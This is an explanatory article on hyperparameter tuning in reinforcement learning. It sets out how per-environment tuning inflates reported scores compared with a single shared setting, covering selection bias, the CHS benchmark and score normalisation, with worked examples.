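# Per-environment tuning versus one shared hyperparameter setting in reinforcement learning: how much of a reported score is environment overfitting

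## How hyperparameters are chosen in reinforcement-learning experiments

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Before learning starts, the researcher sets the algorithm's hyperparameters, which are values that control how learning proceeds, such as how strongly each new experience changes the program's estimates. Scores depend heavily on these values, and values that work well on one task often work badly on another. A researcher who compares algorithms on several tasks can therefore search for the best values on each task separately, or keep each algorithm's values the same across all tasks. Separate tuning usually gives higher scores. Some researchers have interpreted the difference as a measure of overfitting, meaning the part of a published score that comes from fitting choices to the test tasks and would not carry over to a new one.

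### Agents, runs and hyperparameters

The learning program is the agent, and the simulated task or game in which it learns is the environment. In Cartpole, a standard small environment, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward, together with a new state. The rule by which the agent picks actions is its policy. A good policy is one with a high expected return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards usually counting for less:

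$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Most published scores are the undiscounted sum of rewards per episode (one game from start to finish), averaged over many episodes.

Three algorithms matter most for what follows. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a neural network to estimate the return from each available action, and mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) trains a policy network directly, with a second network that predicts returns, and limits how much each update can change the policy. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) extends DQN's approach to continuous actions, such as the torque on a robot's joint, by training one network to output an action and another to estimate its value.

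A run is one training of an algorithm from scratch. It involves random draws for the network's starting weights, the agent's exploratory actions and often the environment itself, and a number called the random seed fixes these draws. Runs that differ only in their seed can end with very different scores. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) trained DQN on Cartpole 250 times with one software library's default hyperparameters. Roughly 70% of the runs clustered around a score of 20 and 30% around 250, on a task that counts as solved above 300. The average of three such runs is an unreliable estimate of the average over many.

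DQN's learning rule shows where some of its hyperparameters sit. After an action A in state S has brought reward R and new state S′, DQN changes the network's weights θ by

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \left[ R + \gamma \max_{a} \tilde{q}(S', a) - q(S, A; \theta) \right] \nabla_\theta\, q(S, A; \theta)$$

The bracket is the error, which is the network's old estimate of the return subtracted from a fresh one built from the reward just received and the value of the best next action. The step size α determines how strongly that error changes the weights. DQN draws random samples of past steps from a replay buffer, and the buffer's size determines how far back those samples reach. The target network, q̃, is an older copy of the main network that keeps the target from shifting at every update, and its refresh rate is how often DQN renews the copy. *Averaged-DQN* (2016) lists a step size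 of 0.00025, a refresh every 10,000 steps and a discount factor of 0.99 for DQN's original Atari setup. A hyperparameter setting is one full choice of all such values.

### Sweeps and the two ways of using them

Researchers search for good hyperparameter values by running a sweep, in which they choose a set of settings and run each one one or more times. For DQN, Patterson and colleagues tried eight step sizes, two replay buffer sizes (2,000 and 4,000 steps) and three target network refresh rates (every 1, 8 or 32 steps, where refreshing every step amounts to having no target network), which gives 48 combinations. With three runs per combination in each of six environments, a sweep of this size takes 864 runs for a single algorithm.

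The results form a grid with a row for each hyperparameter setting and a column for each environment. Per-environment tuning takes the best score in each column, and the average of these scores is the per-environment tuned score. To choose one setting for all environments, experimenters average each row and keep the setting with the highest average, called the shared setting or champion setting. The tuning gap is the per-environment tuned score minus the shared setting's average. These averages make sense only if the scores are normalised, meaning rescaled within each environment so that environments with large rewards do not dominate.

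*A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, by Adkins, Bowling and White, reports a large sweep of PPO that shows how much the best settings can differ between environments. The sweep tested every combination of five values for each of four hyperparameters, 625 settings in all, in five simulated environments where a jointed body learns to move. The table gives the best setting for plain PPO in each environment. The actor is PPO's policy network, and the critic is its value network. λ controls how much return estimates rely on observed rewards rather than the critic's predictions, and the entropy coefficient sets the size of a bonus for keeping actions varied.

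| Environment | λ | Entropy coefficient | Actor step size | Critic step size | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 39 |
| Halfcheetah | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 2,312 |
| Hopper | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.00001 | 0.001 | 1,003 |
| Swimmer | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 33 |
| Walker2d | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 761 |

The best PPO setting is different in each of the five environments, so a paper that reported PPO at its best in each one would be reporting five different agents under one name. Some shared settings lose little performance, though. Adkins and colleagues show that one PPO setting is near the top in Halfcheetah but poor in Swimmer, while another is in the top quarter of settings in both.

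### Early warnings and randomly varied environments

Concern about tuning algorithms separately for each environment predates deep reinforcement learning. In *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues (2009) complained that researchers usually tested an algorithm on a few problems, tuned it to each by ad hoc trial and error, and reported whichever version did best on each one. Such results don't show how much tuning the algorithm needed or whether it would fail on a slightly different problem. They called this "method overfitting" and gave Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, as an extreme case. Because the best policy for Mountain Car is already known, a "learning algorithm" that follows it from the first episode and never changes would beat every competitor without being able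 to learn.

They also thought the fault did more harm in reinforcement learning than elsewhere in machine learning. Retuning a supervised learner, which learns from a fixed set of labelled examples, takes only computing time. But a reinforcement-learning agent is often supposed to earn reward while it learns, so every bad setting tried on a new task reduces the reward it earns.

In a follow-up, *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning*, Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues called the problem environment overfitting and gave another reason to worry about it. Designers in this field usually have the simulator itself, so they can generate unlimited data and try as many learning rates and state representations as they like, until there is little they don't know about the test. The group defined overfitting relative to a target distribution, the range of environments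 for which the designer intends the algorithm. Customising an algorithm to that range is ordinary fitting, but customising it so that it does better on the test environments and worse on the rest of the range is overfitting.

A trained policy can also fail on new levels of the game it learned. *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning* documents agents that all reach optimal reward in training but have drastically different test performance. This failure lies in what the agent learned, whereas environment overfitting concerns the choices a researcher made before training.

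Both of the group's papers propose testing on a family of environments as the remedy. They define a generalised environment as a set of environments together with a probability distribution over it. Each run draws a new environment from the distribution, and the algorithm's score summarises its performance over the draws. The 2008 Reinforcement Learning Competition used this scheme, for instance in a helicopter-hovering task where the wind changed from run to run and the agent did not know it in advance. Designers may tune as much as they like, because tuning cannot reveal which environment will be drawn next. However, an algorithm that does well on every version of Mountain Car may still fail on tasks outside that family.

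Whiteson and colleagues tested agents on varied versions of three classic tasks, Mountain Car, Acrobot and Puddle World. They added random disturbances to the effects of actions, applied random transformations to the agent's observations, and varied the starting states. For each type of agent, they ran 3,024 candidate configurations once in each of 25 tuning environments, then tested the best one in 100 new environments. An agent that adapted to the range of its observations clearly beat one with a fixed range wide enough for all the environments, and roughly matched one that was given the correct range in advance. The researchers acknowledged that they had designed the distribution of environments to favour the adaptive agent. Still, a test on a single environment could not have revealed its advantage, because the designer can set the correct range for that environment by hand.

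### Atari and the single setting

The Arcade Learning Environment, released in 2013, gives agents access to dozens of Atari 2600 games through one interface. Its creators did not write the games, so they could not shape them to suit an algorithm. They also proposed that researchers choose hyperparameters on only five training games, freeze them, and then evaluate once on the remaining games.

DQN popularized the use of a single hyperparameter setting across games. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) applied it to seven games without adjusting the architecture or learning algorithm between them. The better-known 2015 version played 49 games with one architecture and one hyperparameter setting.

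DQN's shared setting worked across Atari games partly because DQN clips every reward to the range from −1 to 1. Reward sizes vary widely between games, and in DQN's learning rule the error grows with the size of the rewards. Without clipping, a game that awards thousands of points at a time would produce far larger updates than one that awards single points, and no one step size would suit both. Earlier Atari agents instead divided all rewards by the first non-zero reward they received, according to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, who note that such rescaling makes settings that work across games more feasible. Some of the shared setting's generality therefore came from changing the problem, since clipping leaves the agent unable to distinguish a reward of 1 from a reward of 1,000, as Castro (2025) explains in *The Formalism-Implementation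 Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*.

For some years, using one hyperparameter setting for all tasks was the standard. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) describes the challenge as playing all 57 games with one algorithm and fixed hyperparameters. DDPG's designers likewise used one setting for 20 continuous-control tasks. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015), the games varied so much that it was "not practically feasible to overfit the domain by relying only on tuning". This argument is reasonable when all games share one setting, since a value that improves the score on one game will tend to lower it on another, but it doesn't apply when each game gets its own setting.

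Some later papers still tuned on only a few games. *Learning to Play in a Day* (2016) introduced one new coefficient, tuned it coarsely on Alien, Amidar, Assault and Asterix (the first four games in the alphabet) and used the resulting value on 49 games. *Faster Deep Reinforcement Learning with Slower Online Network* (2021) reported a small random search on six games for its new hyperparameter and no further tuning for the full set of 55. Both scores include the tuning games, and both algorithms took other values from earlier work on Atari, so even these careful papers did not test their settings entirely on new games.

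### More hyperparameters, and the return of per-environment tuning

The number of hyperparameters in reinforcement-learning algorithms has grown over time. Adkins and colleagues counted them for prominent algorithms, excluding those for network architecture. Q-learning, the 1989 method on which DQN builds, has 3: a step size, an exploration rate and a discount factor. DQN has 16, Rainbow (a 2017 combination of several improvements to DQN) has 25, and Agent57 (2020) has 34. Much of the growth comes from adding new hyperparameters to those of earlier algorithms. A version of DQN that replays important experiences more often kept all 16 and added 4, and Rainbow kept those 20 and added 5. Counts have also grown in other families, with 24 for PPO and 41 for DreamerV3, a 2023 algorithm that learns a model of its environment.

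These counts overstate the work of tuning, because most values stay at their defaults. Some of the added hyperparameters were even meant to reduce that work, such as the three in DreamerV3's rescaling step, which is supposed to make the others easier to set. But each added hyperparameter is one more that a researcher could adjust to a particular environment, and nobody can search all the combinations. Two candidate values for each of PPO's 24 hyperparameters would make almost 17 million settings. Adkins and colleagues report that many published results rest on a mixture of defaults and informal hand-tuning of a few key values, such as the step size.

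Computing time explains much of this informality. In 2015, a single DQN-style run on one Atari game took about a week on one graphics processor. A 48-setting sweep with three runs per setting would have taken one processor about 135 years on 49 games, or about 14 years on five. Hardware has become much faster since, but experiments have also grown. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) say that agents are commonly tested on dozens of tasks, each with the equivalent of 30 days of experience, and warn that experiments this large often make it hard to gather enough statistical evidence.

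The early Atari practice of tuning hyperparameters on training games and testing on separate games did not last. Machado and colleagues found that by 2017 researchers were applying this split inconsistently. Some chose hyperparameters on the entire suite, so they tuned and evaluated on the same games, while others tuned for each game separately. Because the standard suite had only 60 games, Machado and colleagues saw a risk of overfitting to it and asked for a return to the split. In their 2024 benchmark paper, Patterson and colleagues judged that the field was in many ways back where it had started with Cartpole and Mountain Car, with per-environment tuning and selective choice of test problems both prominent again. Castro also finds that tuning on a separate set of games has become less common and that papers tend to present results on a single set. He recommends that researchers name both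 the games they tuned on and the games they report, ideally with no overlap.

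## What the gap between tuned and shared scores contains

An algorithm's published score can differ considerably depending on whether researchers tuned its hyperparameters for each environment or used one shared setting. The gap between the two scores is hard to interpret because it combines real differences between environments with random variation between runs.

### The tuning gap

Adkins and colleagues write the tuning gap as a formula:

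$$\Phi(\omega) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \max_{h} \Gamma(\omega, e, h) \;-\; \max_{h} \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|}\sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \Gamma(\omega, e, h)$$

Here Γ(ω, e, h) is the normalised score of algorithm ω in environment e with hyperparameter setting h, and 𝓔 is the set of environments. Both terms use the same scores. They differ only because the left-hand term uses a setting chosen separately for each environment, while the right-hand term uses one setting chosen for all of them. Adkins and colleagues call Φ the algorithm's hyperparameter sensitivity.

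Suppose a sweep covers two environments and three settings, and the scores are true means, with no noise:

| Setting | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 |
| Best in each environment | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The per-environment tuned score is 0.95, the average of setting A's score in environment 1 and setting B's score in environment 2. The shared setting is C, which averages 0.70, although it is not the best in either environment. The tuning gap is 0.25 because C scores 0.3 below A in environment 1 and 0.2 below B in environment 2, an average of 0.25.

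If scores are true means rather than estimates, the gap between the average tuned and shared scores can't be negative, because the best setting in each environment scores at least as well as the shared one. The gap is zero only when a single setting is best, or tied for best, in every environment.

An algorithm can have a zero gap and still be hard to tune, for example if it works at only one exact step size that is the same in every environment. An algorithm can also have a gap even though it is easy to tune in each environment separately. In the DQN results of Patterson and colleagues, many step sizes work in Cartpole and many work in Puddle World, but very few work in both.

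Tuned and shared scores can be equal even when different hyperparameters matter in different environments. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that PPO's most influential hyperparameter was the step size in Acrobot but the clip range, which limits how far one update can move the policy, in Pendulum. If the step size mattered only in Acrobot and the clip range only in Pendulum, one shared setting could use the best step size for Acrobot and the best clip range for Pendulum, and score as well as separate tuning.

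The size of the gap also depends on which environments, settings and hyperparameters the experimenter includes in the sweep. Adkins and colleagues warn that someone could make an algorithm look less sensitive by adding easy environments. If all three settings scored 1.0 in a third environment, the gap in the example would fall from 0.25 to 0.17 with no change to the algorithm. Leaving out setting C instead would raise the gap to 0.35, because no compromise setting would be available. A hyperparameter that the sweep holds fixed cannot contribute to the gap. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) reports that tuning only the learning rate and a few standard optimisation parameters can miss the main source of variation for several algorithms.

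Other fields compute much the same difference under other names. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, compared the best setting for each of 38 datasets with the best single default, for six supervised-learning algorithms. They called the difference tunability and proposed using it to decide whether tuning is worth the time. *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (2026) measures the effect of replacing separate tuning with one universal configuration on nine neural-network training tasks, and treats the difference as a tuning overhead. So a difference that Patterson and colleagues read as overfitting can also be a reason to tune.

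### What luck adds

Experimenters never see the true means, only averages over a limited number of runs. The setting with the highest average in a sweep has usually benefited from luck, so its score tends to exceed its true mean. This excess is selection optimism. The setting may also not be the best one, and the true performance lost by choosing it is selection regret.

For one environment, let μ(h) be the true mean of setting h, let Ḡ(h) be its average in the sweep, and let ĥ be the setting that wins. Then

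$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_h \bar{G}(h)\right] \;\geq\; \max_h \mu(h) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}\left[\mu(\hat{h})\right]$$

The left-hand side is the score a researcher reports, on average, when taking it straight from the sweep. The middle is the true mean of the best setting, and the right-hand side is the average true mean of the setting the researcher picks. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson and colleagues call the left-hand inequality maximisation bias. The right-hand inequality holds because no setting has a higher true mean than the best one. Expected optimism is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, and expected regret is the middle minus the right-hand side, so on average optimism is at least as large as regret.

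Suppose a researcher in the example above tries only B and C in environment 1, where their true means are 0.3 and 0.7, and each run scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. The researcher runs each setting once, keeps the better one, and breaks ties with a coin. At least one of the two runs succeeds 79% of the time, so the average winning score is 0.79. But the researcher picks B, the worse setting, 30% of the time, so the true mean of the chosen setting averages 0.58. Optimism is therefore 0.21 and regret is 0.12. With three runs per setting, optimism falls to about 0.09 and regret to about 0.07.

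Eimer and colleagues measured the effect in real reinforcement learning by tuning PPO on Acrobot with some random seeds and testing the chosen settings on others. Lower numbers are better in their results. DEHB, an evolutionary search method that gives weak candidates only short runs, found settings that averaged 71 on a single tuning seed and 341 on fresh seeds. For random search, the averages were 78 and 137. The environment and algorithm stayed the same, so differences between environments can't explain any part of these increases.

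Using more seeds during tuning helped random search, whose scores with three seeds were 88 in tuning and 99 in testing. It did not help DEHB on Acrobot, where the scores with five seeds were 79 in tuning and 465 in testing. Eimer and colleagues suggest that judging each setting on several seeds makes the search harder. That could explain why a search ends with poor settings, but not really why those settings looked so good on the tuning seeds.

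If all the settings in a sweep are equally good, the winning score is still inflated, but no other setting would have done better, so there is optimism without regret. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) draws this distinction for supervised learning. It argues that inflated scores matter little to someone who is only tuning, because they need to rank the settings correctly, not measure each one accurately. This argument does not apply to a research paper that publishes the winning score.

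They also re-analysed several large tuning studies to see how often noise made a search choose the wrong setting. They counted only searches that at some point found a real improvement over the first setting tried. In about 60% of these, the final choice was truly the best of the settings that had ranked first at any stage. In about 10%, it was worse than the first setting. This comparison is more lenient than regret because it ignores good settings that never ranked first.

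### What fresh runs remove

The usual remedy is re-evaluation, in which the researcher reruns the chosen setting with new seeds and reports only those runs. This removes selection optimism because the new runs were not used to choose the setting. In the example with B and C, the reported score would fall from 0.79 to 0.58 on average.

Re-evaluating with fresh runs doesn't remove regret, because the researcher is still using the setting that won the sweep. Patterson and colleagues point out that a re-evaluated score therefore tends to underestimate what the algorithm could do at its best. They add that many fresh runs can give false confidence. A hundred new runs produce a narrow confidence interval around the chosen setting's mean, but the interval doesn't reflect the chance that ten tuning runs picked the wrong setting.

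Fresh runs also don't remove the tuning gap between true means. Setting A's true mean is 1.0 in environment 1 and setting B's is 0.9 in environment 2, and repeating the runs doesn't change either. Several recent papers re-evaluate with fresh runs but still tune separately for each environment. In its experiments on learning from fixed datasets, *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement* (2026) chooses the best hyperparameters for each environment and then repeats the experiments with 20 additional seeds. Its scores are free of selection optimism, but they still come from a different setting in each environment.

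The shared setting can also perform worse in environments that weren't used to choose it. This loss on held-out environments is its average score on the tuning environments minus its average score on new ones. Some loss is likely even without noise, because a setting wins partly by happening to suit the environments in the sweep, just as it can win partly through lucky runs. In the three-setting example, C might score only 0.4 in a third environment, and we couldn't predict this from the first two columns of the table or from more runs in the same environments.

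| Quantity | Cause | Do fresh runs remove it? | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning gap between true means | Environments favour different settings | No | An algorithm that needs less tuning or adapts by itself |
| Selection optimism | Lucky runs inflate the winner's score | Yes | Fresh runs, or more runs during tuning |
| Selection regret | Lucky runs put a worse setting first | No | More runs during tuning |
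| Loss on held-out environments | The shared setting suits the tuning environments in particular | No | More, and more varied, tuning environments |

*Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) shows how these can mix within one paper. It tuned with four seeds and reported results from ten new ones, which addresses optimism on all tasks. For one group of tasks, it tuned on two of the five tasks in each domain and used the resulting setting on all five, so three tasks per domain were held out from the choice. On OCBench, it tuned for each task separately because the tasks differed so much. The two sets of scores therefore support different claims, even though both came from new seeds.

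### Hard cases for the word "overfitting"

Suppose two noise-free environments need different step sizes, one large and one small, and no compromise works well. The tuning gap is large, and anyone who repeats the experiment will get exactly the same scores. Under Whiteson and colleagues' definition, whether the tuned scores are overfitted depends on the designer's target distribution. Choosing a step size for each environment is fitting if an engineer wants a controller for each of these two environments, but it is overfitting if a paper presents the scores as evidence about an algorithm that will run unchanged in other environments.

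Noise alone can produce a gap between tuned and shared scores. Suppose two environments are exact copies of each other, so the true tuning gap is zero. A sweep tries three equally good settings, each of which succeeds in half its runs, with one run per setting in each copy. The per-environment tuned score averages 0.875, which is the chance that at least one of the three runs in a copy succeeds. The best shared score averages about 0.78, because a setting must succeed in both copies to score 1. The measured gap therefore averages about 0.09, and all of it comes from overfitting to the random seeds rather than the environments. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) calls this over-tuning to random seeds, and isolates it by tuning a problem-solving program on a single problem, so that only the seeds differ between tuning and testing.

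With fresh runs, the measured gap can be negative. Suppose the settings are again B and C, with true means of 0.3 and 0.7 in both copies, and each setting gets one run in each copy. Separate tuning yields an average true mean of 0.58, as before. The shared choice averages 0.61, because it uses two runs per setting and so picks the wrong one less often. Patterson and colleagues found the same pattern with DQN on their six small tasks. With ten or fewer runs per setting, per-environment tuning lost several times more true performance through wrong choices than the shared setting did. They call this loss "bias" and connect it with over-optimistic published results, but their formula subtracts the true mean of the chosen setting from that of the best one, so it measures selection regret.

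*Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, by Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown, measures how much of a similar gap is noise for programs that solve logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems. Researchers in that field compare the best single solver with an imaginary one that always picks the best solver for each problem, so solvers correspond to hyperparameter settings and problems to environments. On 50 randomly generated problems, the best single solver had an average penalised time of 21,350 seconds. Picking the fastest of 21 solvers for each problem, based on one run apiece, gave 5,961 seconds. Picking the solver with the best average over 50 runs gave 8,367 seconds. Noise therefore created about 15% of the original gap, and most of the rest reflected solvers that really were better on different problems. The proportion in reinforcement learning could be quite different,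 since it depends on how noisy the runs are and how many each setting gets.

A shared setting can also be overfitted. Researchers who keep adjusting an algorithm on the same 50 or so Atari games will end up with a setting that suits those games, even if they never tune for one game alone. Whiteson and colleagues describe a related problem, "uncertainty overfitting", which arises when designers know exactly how the test environments are generated, but those environments only approximate the ones that matter. Patterson and colleagues concede that researchers can exploit their shared-setting benchmark through extensive tuning.

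The gap between tuned and shared scores may not include overfitting from choices that every setting has in common. Atari agents normally repeat each chosen action for four frames, which replaced the earlier standard of five when DQN appeared. Castro shows that changing this number, or the number of recent frames the agent sees at once, can have a large effect on DQN's scores. If every setting in a sweep repeats actions for four frames, that choice adds nothing to the gap, however well it suits Atari. Only tests on other environments could show how much it helps there.

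### When a drop in score is environment overfitting

Patterson and colleagues interpret a larger drop in an algorithm's score under a shared setting as a sign of more environment overfitting when researchers report per-environment tuning. This interpretation requires several assumptions, some safer than others.

The drop has to come from the environments and not from luck. In their experiment this is mostly a reasonable assumption. They chose the best setting for each environment from 250 runs, which leaves little room for optimism or regret. But they chose the shared setting from only three runs per environment, to imitate a cheap experiment, and then measured its performance with many more. The average drop is therefore

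$$\text{drop} = \text{tuning gap} + \text{selection regret of the shared choice}$$

The second term would exist even if the experimenters had tuned for the right target. It is probably the smaller of the two for most of their algorithms, because the shared setting is chosen using three runs from each of six environments. Still, repeating the experiment with more tuning runs should give a somewhat smaller drop for the same algorithms.

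The interpretation also assumes that users will apply the algorithm to new environments without retuning it. I think most of the disagreement is about this assumption.

If users keep a fixed setting, they won't get the extra score from separate tuning in their own environments, so it is right to call that extra score overfitting. Patterson and colleagues give the example of a program that controls the cooling of a data centre, where trying even a handful of settings on the real system may be unrealistic. But if every new user can first run the same sweep in a simulator, they will get the extra score each time. They reuse the tuning procedure rather than a particular setting, so the gap measures specialisation, and a re-evaluated per-environment score is a fair forecast of what users will get.

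This defence has a limit, because the hyperparameter sweep can find a good policy without the algorithm learning anything. Whiteson and colleagues describe a Mountain Car "algorithm" that only follows a known policy. If its hyperparameters included the policy itself, a large enough sweep could find a good policy in any environment, so the tuning procedure would transfer perfectly even though the algorithm learned nothing. A performance forecast for users who retune is therefore informative about the algorithm only if it also counts the runs spent on tuning. Whether papers should report such scores is a separate question from what to call the gap.

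For users who do not retune, the gap is more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it. It treats the shared setting's score as what a new environment would yield, but the experimenters chose that setting on the very environments in which they measured it. When a user takes the shared setting to a new environment, the expected shortfall from the published tuned score is

$$\text{shortfall} = \text{tuning gap} + \text{loss on held-out environments}$$

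assuming that true means are available. If the test environments are a random sample of those the user might face, the held-out loss is zero or positive on average, so the tuning gap is a lower bound on the expected shortfall. In the three-setting example, a user who read the tuned score of 0.95 and took C to a new environment where it scored 0.4 would fall short by 0.55, of which the tuning gap accounts for 0.25.

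The held-out loss may be small where environments resemble each other. *PMO-Dock* (2026), a benchmark for programs that design drug-like molecules, compares settings chosen for a whole category of tasks with settings chosen for each task. For a method called Saturn, settings transferred well between tasks in one category, and the gap to the per-task best was small. But a small gap on a narrow set of environments is weak evidence about distant ones. DQN looks insensitive to its hyperparameters across Acrobot, Cartpole and Mountain Car, and a researcher who tested only those three would not have foreseen its sensitivity on Puddle World.

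## How one setting is chosen for all environments

The shared setting is the one with the highest average score across environments. To compute that average, experimenters must put scores from different environments on a common scale and decide how many runs each setting gets. They could also replace the average with another summary, such as the score in the worst environment. All of these choices can change which setting is chosen, and therefore the size of the tuning gap.

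The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark (CHS) of Patterson and colleagues is a complete procedure for choosing one hyperparameter setting for all environments. *Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning for Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2024), the published conference version, calls it the Cross-environment Hyperparameter Tuning Benchmark.

### The four steps of CHS

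Experimenters start with a set of environments and a set of hyperparameter settings for each algorithm. For each algorithm they then do the following:

1. Run every setting in every environment a small number of times. Patterson and colleagues suggest fewer than 30 runs and mostly use three.
2. Normalise the score of each run, so that every environment uses the same scale.
3. Average each setting's normalised scores over all environments, and keep the setting with the highest average.
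4. Run that one setting many more times in every environment, for example 100 times, and report only these fresh runs.

In symbols, the third step selects

$$h_{\text{CHS}} = \arg\max_{h} \; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{E}|} \sum_{e \in \mathcal{E}} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} N_e(G_{e,h,i})$$

where G is the score of run i with setting h in environment e, n is the number of tuning runs, and N is the normalisation for that environment. Each algorithm gets its own champion setting, and experimenters compare the algorithms at their champions.

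The fourth step is meant to remove selection optimism. Patterson and colleagues hope the procedure will also change what designers do next. Designers can fix an algorithm's hyperparameters for good if one setting works in every environment, and otherwise they know that the algorithm itself needs work.

### Scoring a run by the share of runs it beats

For the second step, Patterson and colleagues adapted a method that Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had introduced. For each environment E, they pool the scores of all runs, from every algorithm and every setting. The normalised score of a run is the fraction of the pool that scored strictly lower:

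$$\text{CDF}_E(x) = \frac{n_E(\text{below } x)}{n_E}$$

Here x is the run's raw score, the denominator is the number of runs in the pool, and the numerator is the number of those runs that scored below x. CDF stands for cumulative distribution function, which gives the share of results below (or at) each value.

In Mountain Car, for example, the agent loses one point per time step, so if episodes end after 500 steps, a run that never reaches the goal scores −500. Suppose the pool holds eight runs, scoring −500, −500, −480, −300, −210, −200, −190 and −150. The best run beats seven of the eight, so its normalised score is 7/8, or 0.875. The −480 run beats two and gets 0.25. Both −500 runs beat none and get zero.

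Suppose one setting produced the −480 and −150 runs and another produced the −300 and −210 runs. The first setting has a higher average CDF score than the second (0.56 versus 0.44) but a worse mean return (−315 versus −255). The rankings differ because CHS normalises each run before averaging, and the CDF does not reflect how far apart neighbouring scores are. The best setting by CDF score therefore may not be the best by mean return, even in a single environment.

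A CDF score also depends on what else the experimenters tried. If they added eight more failed runs at −500 to this pool, the two settings' scores would rise to 0.78 and 0.72, and the difference between them would halve, even though neither setting had improved. CDF scores from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers used the same pool.

Jordan and colleagues see an advantage in this relativity. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 in some environment may be much harder than going from 0.8 to 0.89, but the two steps count equally if the raw scores are only rescaled linearly. With the CDF, an improvement counts for more if it passes many other runs, and the number it passes is a rough measure of how much luck or skill the improvement takes.

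### Percentiles and human players

Adkins and colleagues used a different scale for their PPO sweep. In each environment, they found the 5th and 95th percentiles of the observed performance and mapped these to 0 and 1:

$$\text{percentile score} = \frac{\text{setting's mean} - \text{5th percentile}}{\text{95th percentile} - \text{5th percentile}}$$

The setting's mean is its average performance over its runs in that environment. If the 5th percentile is 100 points and the 95th is 2,100, a setting that averages 1,600 gets 0.75, and one that averages 2,300 gets 1.1. This scale preserves the relative distances between scores, so it ranks settings within an environment by their means. Adkins and colleagues preferred it to min–max scaling, which sets the worst result to 0 and the best to 1, because percentiles vary less from one experiment to the next. They note that a different normalisation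 could give different sensitivity values.

Jordan and colleagues give two reasons to be careful with min–max scaling. One very bad algorithm, such as one that always repeats the same action, pushes all the others' normalised scores close to 1 and makes the environment look easy. Scaling by the lowest and highest possible scores instead doesn't solve the problem. Random play gets a normalised score of 0.91 in an environment where scores run from −100 to 10 and it earns about 0, but only 0.01 in one where scores run from 10 to 1,000 and it earns about 20.

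For Atari, researchers usually compare the agent with people:

$$\text{human-normalised score} = \frac{\text{agent} - \text{random}}{\text{human} - \text{random}}$$

A score of 0 matches random play, and 1 matches a professional human tester. *ANO* (2026) still uses this formula for Atari, and for simulated robots it replaces the human with a trained expert program. The Atari reference scores are fixed in DQN's 2015 paper, so unlike CDF scores, they do not depend on which algorithms an experimenter includes.

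Normalising by human scores, however, gives games very unequal weight. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists the random and human scores for 26 games. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human 30.5, so an agent with 400 points gets a normalised score of 13.8. In Private Eye, random play scores 24.9 and the human 69,571.3, so an agent with 5,000 points gets 0.07. An extra 29 points in Breakout raises the mean normalised score as much as an extra 69,546 in Private Eye. A shared setting chosen by that mean would therefore mostly reflect performance in games like Breakout.

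In *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), one learning method looked far superior to its rivals on average normalised score, entirely because of the game Zaxxon. The effect disappeared on a scale that kept every score between 0 and 1. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) measures agents against human records and caps the score at 200% of the record in games that an agent could play forever. The median across games can replace the mean, but *The Reactor* (2017) points out that the median effectively discards the easiest and hardest games. Scoring 0 on Montezuma's Revenge, a notoriously hard game, then counts the same as scoring 2,500.

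### How the scale can change the winner

Suppose a sweep tries five settings in two environments, with one run each:

| Setting | Raw score, environment 1 | Raw score, environment 2 | Average CDF score | Average percentile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | **0.87** |
| Q | 40 | 80 | **0.70** | 0.73 |
| R | 30 | 70 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| S | 20 | 60 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| T | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | −0.10 |

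The percentile column uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the five raw scores, with linear interpolation. The shared setting is P on the percentile scale and Q on the CDF scale.

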